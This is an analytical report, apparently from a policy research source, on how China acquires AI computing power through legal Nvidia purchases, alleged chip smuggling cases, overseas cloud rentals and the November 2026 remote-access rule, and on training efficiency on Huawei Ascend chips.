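| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 2020 to 2025 | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | about 460,000 |

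The H20 accounts for three quarters of the chips and just under half of the computing power. The H800 accounts for only 6% of the chips but a quarter of the computing power, all of it bought in about a year. It was also the best of these chips for training, despite its slower communication.

Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. They paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), when an H100 itself cost around $25,000. The H20 was the best Nvidia chip they could buy openly, and they were paying partly for its fast memory. After Washington lifted its halt on H20 exports in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip and sales did not resume.

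### The H200 in 2026

Legal sales resumed in 2026 with the much stronger H200, then stopped again. AsiaOne reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China before halting shipments. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia made those sales in a single quarter and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

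The reports do not include the number of chips. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, or close to 100,000 H100e, since an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. The real number is probably lower, because the H200 tends to cost more than the H100. Even so, a single quarter of licensed trade may have added 15% to 20% to all the computing power China had bought legally before.

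Nvidia's H200 sales to China had opponents in both Washington and Beijing. China hawks in Washington wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm American technology. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes that dispute and reports that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day it announced the halt. Beijing was already accepting fewer and fewer H200s by then, according to Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026). Chinese buyers therefore needed the consent of both governments as well as a willing seller, and Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by late November.

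### How diversion works

Smuggled AI chips usually start out in a lawful sale. A server maker sells machines containing the chips to a customer legally allowed to own them, often a company in Southeast Asia. That customer is buying for someone else, and brokers arrange to ship the machines on to China.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two ways of smuggling chips. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, a real cloud company buys large quantities directly from server builders or chip makers and sends some of the chips on. The second is harder to detect because a cloud company has a good reason to order thousands of chips and has a working data centre to show visitors.

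Once the chips are in China, traders can sell them fairly openly, because Chinese law does not forbid it. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings for whole servers that mentioned stock claimed about 1,200 chips on average. If the sellers' claims were true, they had around 100,000 H100s in total in December 2024, though CNAS thinks the data are probably unreliable. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, many of them selling dozens of chips a month. One vendor told a New York Times reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

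Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Demand rose sharply in the three months when the United States blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in that time, and that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that. Nvidia's new B200 was the most sought-after chip, according to the newspaper.

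### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers built by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that assembles machines containing Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that in 2024 and 2025 the three directed servers worth about $2.5 billion to a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, which sent most of them to China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes the allegation that inspectors were shown "dummy" servers after the real ones had left.

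The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the pass-through company ordered. Of that, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. They also allege that the company had nowhere to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China through brokers. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China, which seems reasonable, though the charge is unproven.

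Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang is a fugitive. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan separately indicted nine people, reportedly including an Nvidia senior manager and two Supermicro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

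On 8 December, American prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a fugitive Chinese businessman, to the case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced the charge that Shao, Liaw and Chang diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Supermicro faces no charges. It blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its checks, and told The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) that it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw kept working with Shao after that date, and asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers when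 the real buyer was Megaspeed.

### The dispute over Megaspeed

Suspicion of Megaspeed began because Nvidia found fewer of its chips at the company's sites than Megaspeed had imported. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the machines at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI takes both chip counts from investigative reporting by Bloomberg. The other 50,000 may be in China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI considers it possible that none, some or all of them went to China.

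American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 but have not charged it. The company describes its business as "legitimate and lawful", says it is cooperating with the US government, and has opened an internal inquiry. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but Huang told Congress in December 2026 that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told the House that inspections had shown a real cloud business. The inspections do not clear Megaspeed, because in the second kind of smuggling that CNAS describes, a real cloud company passes on only part of what it buys. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly filing while it examines possible export violations.

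The December indictment makes the case against Megaspeed more serious but does not explain the gap. It concerns Supermicro servers, whereas earlier reporting suggested that Megaspeed got its machines directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres. A court could find that the three defendants smuggled servers for Megaspeed's customers without establishing what happened to the 50,000 chips.

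### Estimating from the export side

Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and roughly what the American laboratory xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only finished chips and servers that physically entered China, so it excludes machines rented abroad and the smuggled memory in Huawei's chips.

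Epoch AI built two models, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains (diversion) and one of chips on sale in China (resale). Every smuggled chip should appear in both, so the two totals should match. Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain number, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to get a range of possible totals.

The diversion model starts from a list of alleged cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, leaving about 30,000 for all the others. Most of the allegations have not been proved in court. A plea deal supports one of the smaller cases, in which Hao Global shipped 1,776 H100s.

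From there the model allows for false reports, for chips that never arrived, and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

total smuggled = alleged H100e × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that journalists or investigators have found. If all 280,000 alleged H100e reached China, the total smuggled would be 350,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80%, or 2.8 million at 10%.

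Epoch AI discounts the chip counts in these cases before it makes this division. A simplified version of its calculation counts three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the rest, using the middle of Epoch AI's range for each large case. That gives about 190,000 H100e, which falls to about 153,000 because Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate.

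| Detection rate | Total if all 280,000 H100e arrived | Total after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,120,000 | 610,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 310,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column runs from 190,000 to 1.53 million. Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion gives 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000, so the detection rate alone can account for almost all of the uncertainty on this side. Epoch AI uses a central detection rate of 25%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That argument is sensible, but an analogy with tax evasion is weak evidence for a rate that can change the estimate eightfold.

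Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e, which looks too confident. If only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China and none of Megaspeed's missing chips did, the known cases would come to about 60,000 H100e. Even if just 25% of smuggled chips had been detected, the total would then be only 240,000. This reading of the evidence is probably too strict, since prosecutors allege that most of the Supermicro servers arrived, but it is possible.

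### Estimating from the market in China

The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that companies bring in without using the grey market, assuming that vendors and brokers handle about 82% of the trade. For example, 75 vendors with sales of 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in a year, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000.

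The 2025 figures are less certain. Fewer reporters counted vendors that year, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also raised the upper limit on sales per vendor for the months of the H20 ban, to include traders as large as Gate of the Era. The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years combined, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the models by taking a weighted average of their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model because its cases include specific quantities. Each model has a long tail of very high totals, so averaging the draws raises the median to 660,000, closer to the higher of the two results. It also narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one model is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the models' errors have different causes.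 But the models use some of the same press reports, and five cases appear on both lists, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### How the estimates compare

CNAS published the first of the three main estimates, about 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000 H100e.

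| Estimate | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Total, H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, while Epoch AI estimates that about a third of them were older and weaker. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth about two and a half H100s. By its estimates, the average smuggled chip was worth about 0.9 of an H100 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. The Supermicro charges and the Financial Times' reporting both mention B200s, so Epoch AI's mix for 2025 is better supported.

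Agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale model borrows from CNAS's method. All three are also sensitive to single discoveries. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30% from 240,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. The discovery of another scheme that large would raise the estimates again.

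By ChinaTalk's count, China smuggled in about as much computing power as it bought legally (452,000 H100e smuggled and 460,000 bought). By Epoch AI's count, it smuggled in over 40% more than it bought legally. The comparison slightly overstates smuggling's relative size, because the H20s in the legal total are better at inference than their H100e rating suggests.

### Commercial buyers and the Chinese state

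The known buyers in these cases are mostly companies. One broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Ordinary AI developers wanted the chips too. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was known, and only two had used Chinese chips. This demand, with resale prices up to twice the original, is enough to explain a large smuggling trade without government backing.

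Prosecutors do allege links to the Chinese military. They say one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems, and that the defendants' customers included a conglomerate with military ties. Gooding, in *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows*, quotes the US attorney in charge of the case on customers "with ties to the Chinese military". If this is true, smuggled servers went to companies that also work for the armed forces. It does not follow that a military unit ordered, paid for or used them. (Army tenders that ask for Nvidia chips are separate evidence of what the military wants.)

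Megaspeed's links to Chinese intelligence are harder to judge. *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China’s spy agency* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report in which American officials said that several current and former Megaspeed executives had kept in touch with China's Ministry of State Security, and that some may have worked as its assets. The best-known executive is Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with her. China denies that she has links to its intelligence services. The officials said they had seen no evidence that the ministry set up Megaspeed as a front, and did not say what the executives and the agency discussed. An intelligence service might cultivate these people to learn about Nvidia, to get chips, or both.

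No public case shows the Chinese government organising the smuggling. Prosecutors have not published the kind of evidence that would show this, such as official orders, state money for the purchases, or delivery to a state unit that had asked for the chips. The government does tolerate the trade, since the chips are legal to sell in China. Beijing's limits on H20 and H200 imports suggest that it was not trying to bring in every Nvidia chip it could. However, those limits are weak evidence about the military, which may want the best hardware while civilian companies buy from Huawei.

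A state buyer would not need a large operation. Dealers in China sell chips in lots of a few dozen to a few hundred, and a cyber unit could buy them through an ordinary company. A purchase of that size would be almost impossible to detect in estimates with a margin of error of hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Penalties and resources

In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent illegally to China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Most of that came from two companies, and neither case involved smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million for shipping chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary, and Cadence agreed to pay $95 million after its employees transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university. The US government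 can make large American companies pay because they have assets it can seize, but a shell company can close and a broker in China is out of reach, as Shao and Chang seem to be.

Enforcement spending has also been small compared with the profits from smuggling. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported deals, while BIS spent $55 million a year enforcing export controls. Congress has now given the bureau another $44 million, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which Gerut says would double the export-control workforce.

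Companies' own checks stop some orders. Three people were arrested in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to buy 750 servers for $170 million using false papers that named a buyer in Thailand. A supplier's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. In Florida, prosecutors say a fake property company got 400 A100s to China before the authorities disrupted two further shipments. Both schemes were far smaller than the one in the Supermicro case, where the accused allegedly included people inside the company whose checks should have stopped it.

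### Inspections and location checks

An inspection can confirm that servers are present on the day of the visit, but not that they will stay. If the allegations about dummy servers are right, an inspector can also fail to notice that the real ones are gone. The appliance maker's order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, but they came to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists those 2,400 chips as successfully diverted.

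CNAS proposes using the chips themselves to help verify their location. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. The owner could use this to prove that a chip is still in Malaysia, for example, without revealing what it is computing. CNAS suggests that BIS could require such proof as a condition of export licences.

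The Chip Security Act would require location checks by law. The bill advanced toward a full House vote in March 2026. In *AI Chip Smuggling*, Kozlowskyj (2026) expects chip companies to resist it because of the cost and complexity. A location check would reveal a missing chip in days or weeks, while the Supermicro investigation took more than a year. But it can't bring the chip back, and it does nothing about chips already in China that never had the software. Kozlowskyj also expects smugglers to move to new jurisdictions, and by December Stanciuc was reporting that some had turned to Europe.

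### Running chips without Nvidia's help

Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and calls unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure". The company has an interest in saying so, but the lack of support is a real problem for large clusters. With thousands of chips working on one training run, some will fail every few days, and a fault in the network or cooling can stop the whole job. ChinaTalk questions how useful much of the smuggled stock is for clusters of this size, but leaves open how well engineers from outside Nvidia can repair the hardware.

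A small hacking team may need only a few servers running a trained model, and these are much easier to maintain. If one breaks, the others keep working, and the owner can use it for parts or buy a replacement on the grey market.

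## Renting chips in other countries

A smuggled chip comes without Nvidia's support, and the people who move it risk prison. A Chinese company can avoid both problems by renting the same kind of chip from a data-centre operator in Malaysia, who buys it lawfully and maintains it. The company's engineers in China upload their code and training data, start the job remotely and download the finished model. The chip never enters China, and until November 2026 the rental needed no American licence.

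This legal position was older than the chip controls. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS could still have attached conditions to the chips that foreign data centres bought, but *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that it had not. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using a chip remotely and having it, and called remote access "a feature of the last policy".

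Renting also let Chinese companies get round limits on the quality and number of chips they could buy. According to King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, they could not buy Blackwell chips, and H200 licences were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer. Rentals had no cap and included Blackwells.

### Who rents to Chinese companies

The largest deals are for clusters that a provider builds for one customer. ByteDance has two prominent deals of this kind in Malaysia, one with Oracle in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and one with Aolani Cloud, a much smaller provider. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Aolani was deploying about 36,000 B200s for ByteDance in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware before the deal. Providers need long commitments to justify spending on this scale, and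 Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

Chinese companies also rent chips from large cloud companies inside the United States. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American chips is in the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). ByteDance accounts for most of that, with the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026 (range 10,000 to 200,000). Some of these chips may not benefit Chinese AI laboratories, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders.

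Smaller specialist providers that mainly rent out AI chips, often called neoclouds, are the least understood part of the market. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers repeatedly asking neoclouds for capacity, but could not find out how many providers had agreed.

Four arrangements have published chip counts or estimates:

| Customer | Location | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
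| ByteDance | United States, several providers | 60,000 Blackwells (estimate for the end of 2026) | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, Aolani Cloud | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
| Tencent | Japan, a local cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 |

The last column counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s. Tencent's contract, signed in December 2025, was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip. INF Tech was training systems for finance and science. Tan judges that its 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

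### Estimating the total

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than they got from any other channel. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which ChinaTalk also used to estimate smuggling. ChinaTalk gave each known project a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is public, and wide for the ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor, which is the biggest variable in the estimate. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

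The four arrangements in the table total about 280,000 H100e, just over a quarter of ChinaTalk's median estimate. Most of the rest of that estimate depends on guesses about the size of the Johor cluster and others, and on the multiplier. The four major American cloud providers could settle the matter, but when ChinaTalk asked what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, none would say.

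King estimated upper and lower limits instead. She started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips that went to China, to companies that do not sell cloud services and to American frontier laboratories. That left about 9 million available for commercial rent, which is a very loose upper limit on what China could rent. Her lower limit, 670,000, is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's median is about one and a half times her lower limit.

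The newer estimate of American rentals allows another rough check. If ByteDance's 60,000 Blackwells make up most of the 13% in the United States, China's total must be at least 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.15 million H100e. This total is close to ChinaTalk's figure, but it is for the end of 2026, several months later, and it is as uncertain as the ByteDance estimate, which has a twentyfold range.

A total of around a million is therefore plausible, but ChinaTalk's range looks too narrow. ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the top of its range is only three times the bottom, while for smuggling the top is seven times the bottom. The total may also mix chips reserved for Chinese companies with chips they could rent, since ChinaTalk notes that American customers could presumably use part of the same capacity.

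### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies probably can't use this capacity for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a network. A commenter on the article disputed this and is mostly right.

Johor is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 45 milliseconds for the round trip, and somewhat longer on real cables. The engineers in Beijing only send instructions and read reports, so even a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to them. The chips, which have to exchange results in far less than 45 milliseconds at every step of training, are all in Johor and linked by the data centre's own network.

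Moving the data is not much of an obstacle either. A training set of 15 trillion word-pieces, stored at four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes. Uploading it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about thirteen hours. Downloading a finished model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes under fifteen minutes.

Latency is a problem when a company trains one model on chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan at the same time, so ChinaTalk's million H100e are not comparable to a single American cluster of that size. But individual sites are large enough to train a model on their own. Aolani's 36,000 B200s have far more computing power than the roughly 25,000 older chips that trained GPT-4. Latency also hasn't stopped companies from training abroad. Tan and the House Select Committee both cite reports that Alibaba trained its newest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres.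 The committee adds that Chinese companies run much of their simpler inference on domestic chips.

Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger barrier for some work, such as training on customers' conversations. But a company can train on public text and code overseas and do the rest at home.

### The rule of November 2026

The US government began to close off overseas chip rentals after Moonshot, a Beijing developer, released its Kimi K3 model. By August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The resulting rule took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026).

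*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. BIS will decide applications case by case. Its reasons for the rule include "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption".

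"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's arithmetic power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Aolani's cluster for ByteDance is more than a hundred times larger than that.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, apparently without any of them needing a licence. That arrangement would be awkward for training a large model but would work well for inference.

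The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if the chips originally went there for another customer. Providers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers.

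Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses videos or products for users, are exempt. This could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. The same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, and a provider that does not check what they are used for may not notice the change. American-owned companies also have an exemption, but only from the separate licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries. Oracle can use this exemption to receive chips in Johor, Malaysia, but may still need a licence to serve ByteDance there.

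The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Six months earlier, Tan had warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. BIS has little power to stop this, because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

### Knowing the customer

Enforcement depends on providers and chip sellers finding out who their customers are. The rule requires "robust due diligence", including checks on indirect ownership. BIS threatens to add people who help with evasion to the Entity List, and to impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate it.

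A provider can easily confirm that ByteDance is Chinese, but it has more trouble tracing who owns a new Singapore company held through two other companies. Tan writes that customers might also hide by using shell companies, disguising their location with virtual private networks, or dividing large jobs among several data centres so that no provider sees the full amount. BIS already struggles to police physical shipments, so most of the work would fall on providers, which earn money from the customers they are supposed to refuse. Tan proposes concentrating the strictest checks on known Entity List companies and their affiliates, and auditing customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power. This seems a sensible use of limited staff, though it would miss small users.

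ChinaTalk recommends that providers identify their customers to the government even if nobody blocks the rentals, because officials otherwise cannot tell how much computing power China has. The Biden administration proposed such a requirement in January 2024.

### Early effects and Congress

Chinese companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity overseas before the rule appeared, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all overseas access. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and favours foreign providers. Its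 next model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026).

Faisal also reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and may release it in early 2027 or later. The new rule almost certainly did not cause the delay, since it was a week old and existing providers still had most of their 90 days left, but it could prolong it. American companies were also cracking down on distillation, the copying of their models' abilities. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the rule and the crackdown as a joint threat, and their effects will be hard to separate.

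Some analysts expect the rental business to keep growing anyway. Rogelberg cites a SemiAnalysis forecast, published after the rule, that large Chinese technology companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. Much depends on how many licences BIS grants. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group considers both strict enforcement and a bargain with Beijing, and thinks an outcome between the two is more likely.

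The Remote Access Security Act would go further than the rule by treating remote access as an export. BIS could then require licences for rentals inside the United States as well, and punish providers that failed to comply. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. Tan sets out the main objections. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025, and foreign data centres might buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. The US government would also lose a way to see what Chinese developers are doing.

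### What a military or intelligence service could gain

That last objection is also a reason for a Chinese intelligence service to be wary of renting. A cloud provider knows who pays, when they connect and how many chips they use. Providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. American surveillance law also lets the government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. A hacking unit that kept its attack tools and target lists on such machines could expose an operation, and the provider could cut it off halfway through. (Units can also rent inside China, as the PLA has done from a domestic firm.)

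At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have nevertheless sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, by Tan's count. They may not have obtained it, and "state-linked" covers far more than military and intelligence units. A front company could reduce the risk of discovery, especially for a small job. The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 95 servers with eight H100s each, so a team that wanted a few servers to run a published model would be far below it.

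Commercial training abroad is probably more useful to the Chinese state than secretly renting chips. ByteDance or Alibaba can openly train a model in Malaysia with no military user involved. Once the company has downloaded the model, the chip provider can't see how it is used or take it back. The company can then run it in China on domestic chips or H20s and supply it to a government customer. If the company publishes the parameters, a cyber unit can download them without contacting it.

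## Turning chips into training clusters

A Chinese company that trains a large model at home, instead of on rented machines abroad, has to make thousands of chips work on one job. Their combined speed always falls short of the total on paper. Besides waiting for data from one another, the chips lose time to faults and clumsy software. Engineers use the word utilisation for the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic:

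utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

Training a model on one token (a word-piece) takes about six operations for each parameter in use. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and about four more go into working out how to correct it, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide advises engineers to aim for more than 40% utilisation and to look for faults if it falls below 30%.

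### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 0.8 PFLOPS (0.8 × 10^15 operations a second), and needs 5 × 10^24 operations for a training run. That is enough to train a model that uses 48 billion parameters at a time on about 17 trillion tokens. At 30% utilisation the cluster performs:

10,000 × 0.8 × 10^15 × 0.30 = 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second

The run then takes about 2.1 million seconds, or 24 days. At 15% utilisation it takes 48 days. To finish in 24 days at that rate, the developer would need 20,000 chips, and probably more, because utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows. For a country short of chips, engineering that doubles utilisation can therefore help as much as doubling the number of chips.

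The 0.8 PFLOPS is a round figure for Huawei's Ascend 910C at 16-bit precision. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) assumes 0.6, which would lengthen the 24 days to 32. The 30% is realistic for a team that knows the hardware well, since *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei reached 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

Nvidia's customers do not always get a higher percentage of a chip's peak performance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300. But the B300's 16-bit peak is 2.25 PFLOPS, so each chip still did about 0.47 PFLOPS of useful work, twice as much as a chip in the example.

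### Where the time goes

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is the best public account of lost time on Huawei hardware. It describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute adapted DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, on Ascend 910Cs, and reports utilisation of only 11.67% with the published open-source recipe.

Communication took 52.2% of the chips' working time in the step the team profiled. Nearly half of that went on combining partial results, because several chips shared the arithmetic of each layer or worked on different batches of data. Another 37% went on passing work between groups of chips in a pipeline, where each group handles some of the model's layers. Much of this time was spent waiting, since some groups had more to do than others. Each half of a 910C has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the standard recipe had to split layers among more processors, which added to the communication.

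The calculations were inefficient too. One training step ran more than 200,000 small programs, called kernels, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds. Starting so many programs and moving data between them wastes time. The slowest kernel came from DeepSeek's method of attending to only part of a long text, and it used the chip's arithmetic units less than 10% of the time.

The team changed how it split the model, overlapped communication with calculation, merged small kernels and used an AI agent to rewrite others. One kernel became almost twelve times as fast, though the slowest gained only about 20%. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, so 1,000 chips could do work that would have needed roughly 2,900 with the original setup.

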